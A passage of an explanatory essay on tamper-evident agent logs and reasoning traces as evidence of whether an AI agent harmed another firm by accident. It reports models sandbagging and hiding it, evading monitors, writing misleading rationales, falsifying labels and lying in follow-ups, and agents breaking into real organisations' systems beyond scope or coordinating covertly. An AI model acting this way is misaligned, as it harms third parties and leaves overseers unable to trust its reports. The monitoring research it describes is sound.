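The price depends mostly on how often A makes a deposit. For 100,000 entries with a deposit after every 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. At one entry a second, A would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite anything. Depositing after every 1,000 entries would cut the price on the cheaper network to 23 cents but give A almost 17 minutes. The flood's 20,000 entries would need 200 deposits at one per 100 entries, costing about 46 cents in total on the cheaper network.

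An operator can also delay a deposit when it has something to hide, so somebody has to watch for gaps. The outsider holds only fingerprints of the entries, so if A loses the entries, the root can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Receipts that both sides sign

A and B can also make every message between them a deposit. In PeerReview, a system for computers whose owners don't trust one another, a sender logs the message, then signs the entry's number and fingerprint with its private key. It sends the message with this signature and the previous entry's fingerprint, so the recipient can recompute the new entry's fingerprint and confirm that the sender logged exactly this message. The recipient then logs the message too and sends back a signed receipt of the same kind.

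With this scheme, B would have 10,000 signed statements from A after the flood, each fixing the whole of A's log up to that request. A could not later insert a timeout between the first and second requests. The scheme would also protect A if B exaggerated, because B would need 15,000 of A's signatures to support a claim of 15,000 requests.

Other participants act as witnesses. They collect a machine's signed statements, pick the earliest and the latest, and request all the log entries between them. A machine that has kept conflicting versions of its log can't produce a single chain that fits all its statements. The witnesses then run a reference copy of the machine's program on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference is evidence that a third party can check without trusting the accuser. If a machine doesn't answer, the others can't tell whether it is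 refusing or the network has failed, so they treat it as suspect and stop dealing with it until it answers.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design. First, whenever a machine breaks its protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, the correct machines eventually expose the culprit or an accomplice, or suspect it permanently. Second, no correct machine is ever exposed or permanently suspected. An honest operator wants the second guarantee because it means that a correct machine can always clear itself. Both guarantees require that the programs are deterministic, that nobody can forge signatures, that messages eventually arrive, and that each group made up of a machine and its witnesses has at least one honest member.

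The team ran PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many recipients. Each signed statement took 156 bytes, and the delay from signing was noticeable only for short messages on a local network. Traffic was the larger burden. It grows with the square of the number of machines if the system must catch every fault, which limits the system to a few hundred machines. If participants accept a small chance of missing a fault, traffic grows only with the logarithm of that number. Neither growth rate is a concern for two firms that check each other.

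Receipts can't show whether B's answers reached A late, as A claims in the booking dispute. B knows when it sent each answer but can't prove when the answer arrived, because networks delay and lose messages. A saboteur could receive the answers, wait to acknowledge them and log timeouts. Haeberlen and colleagues accept this limit. In their system, a machine that ignores messages, but sends only messages that a correct machine would send, is suspected only until it acknowledges them. Receipts do establish the order in which A acknowledged and sent messages. If A acknowledged B's first answer before sending its own second request, A's claim that the first request timed out is false.

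### Recording a whole computer

PeerReview has to be built into each program, which requires access to the source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed this requirement by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Both sides agree beforehand on a copy of everything installed on it. The system then logs all messages and every other event that could affect the outcome, such as the exact moment of a timer signal. An auditor starts from the agreed copy, feeds in the logged events and checks that the machine sends the same messages.

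They tested the idea on cheating in the shooting game Counterstrike. All 26 cheats they downloaded had to be installed on the player's simulated computer, so a replay from the agreed copy would expose them all. Four, such as unlimited ammunition, would be detectable however someone programmed them, because no correct run of the game could produce the same messages. A determined player could rebuild the other 22 to escape detection, for example by moving an automatic aiming program to a separate device that sends false mouse movements to the game. Recording lowered the frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, added about 5 milliseconds to the network delay and produced about 148 megabytes of compressed log an hour.

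The most important limitation for an accident claim is that an audit only compares the machine with the agreed software. If a bug in that software causes harm, the machine still passes. If A's retry loop was part of the agreed copy, the audit would confirm that A ran the agreed program and had not added a flooding tool, but it would not show whether the loop's programmer was careless or malicious. The auditor also can't verify inputs that don't come over the network. If the log contains an order from A's staff for thousands of reservations, the replay will reproduce the flood without showing whether the order was genuine.

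### What an agent's log has to contain

The techniques so far protect whatever the log contains. Whether it helps with intent depends on what A chose to record. These are the most useful items for the booking dispute:

| Recorded item | What B could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The action the model proposed and, separately, the command that ran | Whether the agent chose one reservation and faulty code sent 10,000 |
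| Inputs, such as instructions, documents and B's answers | Whether a warning that B was overloaded reached the agent |
| Errors returned and response times | Whether timeouts came before the retries |
| Permissions: rules checked, their verdicts, human approvals | Whether a safeguard objected and someone overrode it |
| Versions of the software and its settings | Whether the waiting limit changed shortly before the flood |
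| The source of a delegated task | Whether another agent ordered the reservations |

The first item distinguishes an error in execution from a decision, and the fourth is relevant to knowing indifference. If a rule flagged the traffic and an employee let it continue, A can hardly say that nobody foresaw the harm.

Agent Flight Recorder has fields for all six. One is called "intent", but it holds only the tool the model proposed to use and the details of the request. A request to B looks the same whether the agent wants a reservation or an outage, so this field doesn't record the agent's aim, which an accident claim depends on. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model's vendor may forbid customers to log it.

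Two 2026 proposals differ on how much of an agent's reasoning a log can include. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Neither is a standard, and a draft lapses after six months unless it is renewed or replaced. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. The format can hold the full reasoning text, but some vendors encrypt that text, and an auditor then depends on the vendor's cooperation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) allows only a fingerprint of the reasoning.

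Sharif's format would suit the booking dispute in some respects. Every record has one of five permitted outcomes, including "timeout". Optional fields hold the response time and a fingerprint of the settings at the start of the session. Agents that split into parallel paths must keep a separate session for each, so B could check A's story by counting the loops. With a waiting limit of one second, a single loop sends at most 3,600 requests an hour, so 10,000 requests in an hour would take at least three loops.

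The drawback is that the format forbids raw inputs and outputs and keeps only their fingerprints. B would see that an answer arrived and how long it took, but not whether it contained the words "server overloaded". A fingerprint lets B confirm that a text is the original once A hands it over, so it is useful only if A stored the text elsewhere.

Sharif also has to reconcile an unalterable log with the right to erasure in European privacy law. An operator may replace a record with a marker that gives the reason for the deletion and the old record's fingerprint, and the checking program then accepts the break in the chain. An operator could destroy an awkward record the same way, and B would see that a record was missing but would have to trust A's stated reason.

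Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. Sharif recommends the same for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and at least six months for all others. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not whether its contents are true. A signer can later disown a record by claiming that someone stole the key, which is another reason to register records with an outsider when they are made.

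### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to have logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 sets a minimum storage period of six months. Sharif, writing in March 2026, expected these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. But according to The National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

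Even then, the Act may not help B much. A purchasing agent like A's probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover matters such as recruitment, credit and policing. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the Act requires automatic recording but not cryptographic protection against tampering. An operator could comply with an ordinary file that it can edit. Birkholz and colleagues list a duty to hand over logs, but that duty is owed to the authorities, on a reasoned request. B has to rely on its contract with A to get a log that it can check itself.

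### What logging costs

Tamper-evident logs take little computing time. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one entry in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the program was preparing a deposit for the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial workloads, but the pattern held when they replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent. Signing every record is slower. Sharif estimates that it takes about 2 milliseconds per record, so signing the 20,000 entries of the flood would take about 40 seconds in total. Most calls to an outside service take far longer than signing a record, so an agent would hardly slow down.

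The storage needed depends on how much B wants to be able to check. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 megabytes a day for an agent that produces 10,000 records, or 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, without the raw inputs and outputs. At the rate measured for Counterstrike, an accountable virtual machine fills about 3.6 gigabytes a day, though a game isn't a typical workload. The virtual machine's log can be used to re-run the whole computer, while Sharif's records only describe what the agent did.

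Keeping the raw material is the heavier burden. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can contain passwords, customers' personal data and confidential business information, all of which A must protect, possibly for a year. Methods for disclosing only some entries reduce the exposure when A hands the log over, but A must still guard the full log until then. An operator may also hesitate to create a detailed record of its own carelessness.

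Large logs are also hard to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They had planted the failure and written the queries themselves, so searching by field would probably help less in an unfamiliar incident.

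### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Most work on tamper-evident logs assumes that the computer is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Schneier and Kelsey, promise to protect only the entries written before the takeover. In a dispute about an accident claim, the suspect is the operator, who controlled the computer all along. On B's worst assumption, there was never a trustworthy period for the log to protect, and the outside copies would preserve a false "timeout" entry just as they would a true one.

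Early deposits still force a dishonest operator to lie in advance. A has to write the false timeouts while the flood is under way, and they have to match what B's servers recorded, whereas without early deposits A could wait until B complains and then write a log that fits. Only some saboteurs will prepare that carefully. Suppose every operator with a genuine retry loop can produce a matching log, but only half of the saboteurs can. If B initially puts the probability of an accident at 70%, a matching log raises it to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.15), or about 82%. If A could have written the log afterwards, nearly every saboteur could produce one too, and B's estimate would stay close to 70%.

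Omissions are harder to deal with than false entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder guarantees that nobody has changed the events it received, but not that it received every event, and they say completeness is not one of their goals. An agent that records itself can leave things out, so Birkholz and colleagues' format names the recording tool separately from the agent. The recorder usually sits between the agent and its tools, where every call has to pass. But A also runs the recorder, and could give the agent another route to the tools that bypasses it. Hardware attestation could make this harder by certifying that an unmodified recorder controls the route to the tools. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation for future work and expect some risk to remain even with it.

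B's own records fill part of the gap, since they show which requests arrived and how quickly B's system was answering. Timeouts after one second are plausible if the system normally took three seconds to answer, but not if it was answering in a fifth of a second when the flood began. B has no such check on what happened inside A. If an employee told the agent through an unrecorded channel to keep B busy, or a second agent was watching B's status page to see when B's system went down, A's log and B's servers might contain no trace of it.

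### What the log shows about the retry loop

Suppose A recorded all the items in the table, lodged a root every hundred entries and exchanged signed receipts with B. The log shows that the agent proposed one reservation, that the waiting limit was one second, that three loops ran in parallel and that a timeout preceded every retry. The entries match B's server records, and the outside copies show that A wrote them at the time. B can now be fairly sure how the flood happened and can rule out that someone ordered 10,000 reservations through the logged channels.

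B still doesn't know why the loop had no cap or why the limit was one second, because the programmer made those choices before the first log entry. A fingerprint of the settings can show that the limit dropped from ten seconds to one on the Tuesday before the flood, and an approval field may show who authorised the change. The entries would be the same whether that person wanted faster bookings or an outage at B.

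If a language model decided each time whether to retry, the explanation missing from the log is partly in the model. The log may show that B's system replied "server overloaded" 4,000 times and that the agent sent another request after each reply. This proves that the warning reached the agent. But the log would show the same inputs and actions whether the agent misread the warning as a temporary fault or understood it and carried on.

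## Reasoning traces as evidence of what the agent knew and wanted

A language model that decides whether to retry usually writes out some reasoning first. This reasoning trace may show what the agent took "server overloaded" to mean, whether it expected B's system to fail, and what else it considered doing. If ordinary code made the decision, there is no reasoning trace.

### What different passages would prove

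B might find any of these passages in the trace:

| Passage | Bearing on A's accident claim |
|---|---|
| "No answer within a second, so the booking failed. Try again." | Supports it: the agent held the false belief that A describes |
| "'Overloaded' is probably a brief fault at their end. Try again." | Supports it, but A may have been negligent in not telling the agent when to stop |
| "Our requests may be bringing them down, but I need this booking." | Refutes it: knowing indifference |
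| "Their customers will come to us while they are down, so keep sending." | Refutes it: aim |
| "I could wait ten minutes, but my instructions are to book at any cost." | Shows a rejected alternative and points to whoever wrote the instructions |
| "Retry." | Neither |

B has to read each passage in context. The line "More requests would crash them, so I'll wait" describes the harm, but it helps A because it suggests that faulty code sent the flood after the agent had decided to stop. Automated readers sometimes miss the context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one coding test, the automated reader wrongly flagged some of Sol's traces because they contained temporary hacks that the model had later reversed.

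The same document describes an experiment in which traces did contain evidence of knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with limited intended targets. In a subset of runs where violations were more likely, Astra discussed what was within scope in every trace, and often attacked outside targets anyway. These look like knowing violations, but Astra also frequently raised the possibility in the traces that the whole environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced its actions. An agent that wrongly believed its targets were simulated would cause real harm without realizing it, so a trace can prove that the agent knew the rule and still leave open whether it knew that anyone would be hurt.

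### Silence about the harm

A trace that never mentions B's overload could come from an agent that didn't notice it or from one that noticed, carried on and wrote nothing about it. Guan, Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in a controlled test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They gave a model a cybersecurity question and warned it that its developers would not deploy it if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. One trace contained the plan "So choose C to be wrong." In another run the model also answered wrongly, but its trace contained no such plan, and Guan and colleagues could not tell whether that answer was deliberate or a mistake.

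The absence of an incriminating passage in a trace is stronger evidence of an accident if deliberate harm usually leaves one. B's starting estimate is 70% for accident, and this example assumes that accidents never leave an incriminating passage. If deliberate harm leaves one in 80% of cases, not finding one raises B's estimate to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.06), or 92%. If deliberate harm leaves one in only 20% of cases, the estimate rises to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.24), or 74%. If it never leaves one, the estimate stays at 70%. To do this calculation, B needs to know how often this kind of model, on this kind of task, writes down a reason that it acts on.

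### Omitted reasons, invented reasons and reasons written for a reader

A trace can mislead B even if nobody has altered it. It may omit a reason, for example if the agent registered B's overload but the trace mentions only the customer's deadline. It may contain an invented reason, if the model decided to retry and then wrote a justification afterwards. Or the model may have chosen words that will look good to whoever judges the agent. An omission leaves B without evidence, but an invented reason is worse because it can look exactly like the evidence that A needs.

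In OpenAI's tests, Astra's traces were often short or nearly empty, and left out what a reader needed. When a patient's opinion was added to a set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In a coding task that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this milder wording isn't necessarily deliberate. B would have the same difficulty with a bland trace from A's agent, since the wording alone doesn't show why the agent used it.

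Researchers often test for omitted reasons by planting a hint. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one answer. If the hint changes the answer, it should appear in a faithful trace. Chen and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and OpenAI later drew on it for its own tests. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar experiments, in which hints or biases strongly influenced the answers but rarely appeared in the traces.

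Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may need to produce the text of its trace to reach an answer even though the words don't describe the calculation. Hint tests don't catch this, so experimenters alter the trace and check whether performance falls as expected. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish results from several kinds of test, and found that no leading developer reports a full set.

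### How often a reader can find the reason

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a complete account of the model's computation to compare the trace with. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures something more practical, monitorability, which is how accurately a given reader can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour from what the reader is shown. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the trace. In the underlying paper, Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French, which is useless to a reader who knows no French.

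OpenAI's suite has 13 tests covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in the agent's situation and check whether the reader can tell that the change influenced the result. Others use problems with only a few routes to a solution and check whether the reader can identify which one the agent took. A third group uses tasks whose outcome shows what the model did, such as coding tasks that it can't complete honestly. The first group is closest to a dispute about an accident, because B wants to know why the agent acted.

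The score multiplies the share of true cases that the reader catches by the share of innocent cases that the reader clears. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In almost every setting, readers with the trace did much better than readers who saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model was trying to please its user.

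The largest temptation the check can deter depends on the ratio of the share of cheats caught to the share of honest agents rejected, which B can't work out from the score alone. A score of 0.64 could mean that the reader catches 80% of cheats and clears 80% of honest agents, a ratio of 4, or that it catches 66% and clears 97%, a ratio of 22. Guan and colleagues say that their readers often clear nearly all innocent cases, so most of their scores are closer to the second pattern.

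OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing time and may slightly reduce capability, but an operator that expects to have to prove its innocence could accept those drawbacks in advance.

A good trace still needs a competent reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to rate security analyses by another model, DeepSeek-14B, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the raters saw the original code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the correct answer, they were right 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common rating would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted an argument that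 certain characters would make a program overrun its memory, but a human reviewer rejected the argument as technically wrong.

An independent human expert given the same material agreed with the original human ratings much more often than the jury did. If B asks a language model to read A's traces, B should first test that model on cases with known answers, and also check whether reading the traces helps at all. In a second study, Li and colleagues' reader detected when a hint had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

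### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that training by reward at its current scale did not seem to reduce monitorability much. But nine months later, it reported that Astra's traces were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces, and in several tests it largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of equal length. The gap remained in the health test with the patient's opinion and in a test of destructive actions.

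Readers who saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. This is of limited help with an accident claim because, as OpenAI notes, it can be hard to tell honest mistakes from strategic misbehaviour by actions alone.

Astra can also control how it writes its traces when asked. OpenAI told its models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rules in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Davies and Bearman point out that this ability doesn't make a trace unfaithful, but that a model probably needs it to mislead a reader on purpose.

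OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but that the company saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. If a model causes deliberate harm less often, B starts with a higher estimate that a given harm was accidental. Separately, a clean trace is weaker evidence of an accident when the model is harder to monitor.

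Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although its traces remain readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its traces than an earlier version. The developers use different tests, so readers can't rank the models from these statements. Most of the results also come from the developers' own evaluations. OpenAI has released part of its test suite, including data and code, which would let outsiders run those tests on models whose traces they can see.

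### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into text?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning traces are informative but that their usefulness is fragile. They say a model might write down what matters because it tends to think aloud, which further training could change, or because it can't do the task otherwise.

The second reason is the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing text and then reading it. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can normally understand because models learn from human language.

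Several developments could make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence. Heavier training by reward may push traces away from ordinary language. Developers may train the traces directly, or train the final answers in a way that also affects the traces. New designs may let models do more reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses such a design, and that several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about the effect on Astra itself. Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, and OpenAI is confident that the design does not explain Astra's increased control over its traces.

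Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025, however, that fragility matters less for hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates their argument that a sufficiently difficult task makes the trace a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal its reasoning. On this view, the failures in hint tests occurred because the model could answer the questions without a trace, which left it free to write a justification afterwards.

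Bürger and colleagues tested this with four models on difficult tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without one. Then they added or removed one fact about the patient and compared the results. If a model is right in 50% of runs when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of its correct answers depended on that fact. In the actual diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers with a necessary trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences were almost never mentioned in the traces.

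Their explanation is that a model may need the text for one part of a task but not for another. It might work through the laboratory values in writing but take the patient's sex into account in a single internal step. They still expect a trace to become monitorable when the influence itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, provided that training hasn't distorted the text, so their result limits the counter-argument but doesn't refute it.

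A clean trace supports A's claim much more strongly against a charge of elaborate sabotage than against one of knowing indifference. Planning an outage to coincide with a rival's sale, choosing a volume that would cause it and preparing an excuse would take many steps, so a full trace with no sign of such a plan is fairly good evidence against it. Seeing "server overloaded" and carrying on takes almost no reasoning, so it could leave no sign in the trace. Agents may also be able to carry out longer plans without written reasoning than they once could. According to OpenAI, tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

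Bürger and colleagues' method also can't be used to judge individual answers. It shows that at least 19% of a group of answers depended on the patient's sex, but not which ones. B has only one flood to explain, so it can use such results to judge how much to trust traces from A's model, but not whether this particular trace is complete.

### Looking inside the model

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down might still leave signs in its activations, the numbers its network computes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on DeepSeek-14B's activations to detect whether the model had performed certain steps of a security analysis. These classifiers worked well, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well.

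Li and colleagues then removed the part of the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random part, so the verdicts probably depended partly on what the classifier had detected. In their study of hints, however, seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. Recognising a flaw in code is also much simpler than foreseeing an outage and accepting it. B can't determine from current results of this kind whether the agent did the latter, and A couldn't run such an analysis on a model it rents from a vendor if it has no access to the model's internals.

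### Raw traces and summaries

A may not have the full trace to give. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in its console, but its API returns only a signed code. If A's agent runs on a service that provides only summaries, B would need the vendor's cooperation to see the full trace.

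Li and colleagues warn that a summary of a reasoning trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They argue this but did not measure it. In the booking dispute, the raw trace might read, "Overloaded. Is that us? Probably not. Retry." A summary might read, "The agent met a temporary error and retried." The summary omits "Is that us?", the only sign that the agent considered the harm, and B's view of whether the agent made an honest mistake or was reckless could depend on it. An explanation that the agent writes for its user is even further from the raw trace, since the agent may be trying to persuade.

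A vendor's summary has one advantage over A's own account because A didn't write it, and it could be enough for a minor dispute. How much B gains from the raw text also depends on what else B has. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which the value added by summaries and traces changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. B should therefore ask for A's instructions to the agent along with the trace.

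Vendors have reasons to withhold raw traces. Competitors could use them to train rival models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman suggest giving qualified third parties access instead. Developers have already shared raw traces on agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A similar examiner could read A's trace and report to B without revealing A's business secrets.

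### What routine sharing would do to traces

If operators agreed to exchange traces after every incident, both they and their vendors would benefit from traces that look innocent. Korbak and colleagues warn that even showing traces to users could create pressure to train them to "look safe", because of legal and reputational worries, though they don't recommend for or against showing them. Training a model against incriminating reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

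This is a prediction about incentives, and Korbak and colleagues offer no data from operators who share traces. If it is right, honest operators lose the most. Suppose the share of deliberate harms with incriminating passages in the trace falls from 80% to 20%. A clean trace then raises B's estimate that the harm was an accident from 70% to only 74%, instead of 92%, and an innocent A has no way to make its trace more convincing. An incriminating passage keeps most of its value as evidence, since neither A nor its vendor gains from a false confession.

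Sharing traces only after serious incidents, and only with an independent examiner, should weaken the incentive because fewer people would see them. Operators could also agree to use models whose developers publish monitorability results and don't train the traces directly. B could then watch those results, and a fall in monitorability after sharing begins would be a reason to give clean traces less weight.

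A should also deposit a fingerprint of each trace when the agent acts, before anyone knows about the harm. Language models can produce different reasoning from the same input, so without an early fingerprint B couldn't tell the original trace from a more flattering one produced later. The fingerprint has to cover the raw text, because a fingerprint of a summary only proves that the summary is unchanged. If the vendor doesn't release the raw text, it would have to make the deposit itself.

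B may also want to question the agent afterwards. OpenAI tried this by asking questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with the original prompt, trace and answer still in context. Readers then detected more, especially when the original reasoning was brief. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning trace rather than the model's direct answers.

An agent questioned about its actions may give false or incomplete answers. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research task, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims or withheld corrections. The answers also come after the harm is known, so no earlier fingerprint can verify them. If A asks the questions, it can choose the wording and repeat them until it gets an answer it likes, so B should insist that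 an independent examiner ask the questions and keep every answer.

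## Two incidents of 2026 and what their records could show

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Each said that nobody at the company had intended this. Each also had a log of the agents' actions and their raw reasoning traces, which is the evidence B would most like to have in the booking dispute. Whether the break-ins were accidental turned out to depend on the model, and on whether the question was about the agents or the company that ran them.

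### Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests

The first case rests on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. It is the operator's own account, so everything in it about the models' reasoning comes from the party making the accident claim.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden text (the flag). In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the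 six runs affected the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in total.

In all six runs, the model began with the same false belief, which the operator had planted. The models differed in what they did once there were signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

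In two of those runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This belief about permission was false, but it isn't absurd, because companies do hire people to attack their live systems, and the harm could still count as an accident. Anthropic's closing analysis gives this reason for every run in which a model recognised a real system and kept going, but its description of the incident gives it for only two of the four. The victim would want to read the traces of the other two, because the published facts about them fit knowing indifference at least as well as an accident.

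Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the issuers of the security certificates on its connections and the computers showed the year as 2026.

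Neither reason was sound. The certificates were genuine, and a computer on the real internet in 2026 always gives the year as 2026, so by Bayes' rule the date could not make a simulation more likely. Presumably the model assumed that the present was some earlier year, in which case its belief that it was in a simulation rested on another false belief. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted parts of the test.

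So Mythos 5's trace is evidence of an accident of the "false belief" kind, but a careless one. A person who had just spelled out a danger and then dismissed it on such grounds might face a charge of wilful blindness. Anthropic concedes that, given the effort involved, the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI. It thought it needed a phone number to get the address, and it tried to obtain money to get the phone number.

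The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without prompting.

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | What the published record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, two runs | Decided that the real company must belong to the exercise; continued | A false belief about permission, on thin grounds |
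| Opus 4.7, the other two runs | Recognised a real system; continued | No accident, unless the traces give a reason |
| Mythos 5 | Raised the possibility, then argued it away; continued | A false belief, carelessly held |
| Internal research model | Concluded that the target was real; stopped | A false belief |

The research model stopped its attack, and that is better evidence than anything the models wrote because it is an action. An attack that depends on believing the target is simulated should end when the model no longer believes it. The research model's attack did end then, but Opus 4.7 continued, so at least by that point something else was sustaining its attack. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between the models, since these were isolated incidents in different scenarios and not a controlled comparison.

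### How far Anthropic's account can be checked

As for Anthropic's own responsibility, its account supports the explanation that the environment was misconfigured, and the company comes close to admitting negligence. It lists precautions that could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic only began looking in July, after OpenAI's disclosure.

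The two victims the company had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. An operator that had planned the breaches would have had little reason to tell them, so this favours the company more than any quoted reasoning does.

The victims can compare Anthropic's account with their own server records, but those records can't show the prompt, the misconfiguration or the reasoning. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week, and held back the others to protect the affected organisations. It was also discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the models concerned. About a month later, Anthropic still described that review as planned.

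The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's September assessment, which followed a far larger search, added a fourth incident to the July count. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into third parties' systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* puts the new total at seven runs by four models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the January run in July. But if an operator can overlook a breach while looking for breaches, a harmed party shouldn't take "we found nothing else" as proof that a record is complete.

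### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case was much larger. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents again had to capture flags. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they set up an improvised message board on an internal software store. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there. From the software store, agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

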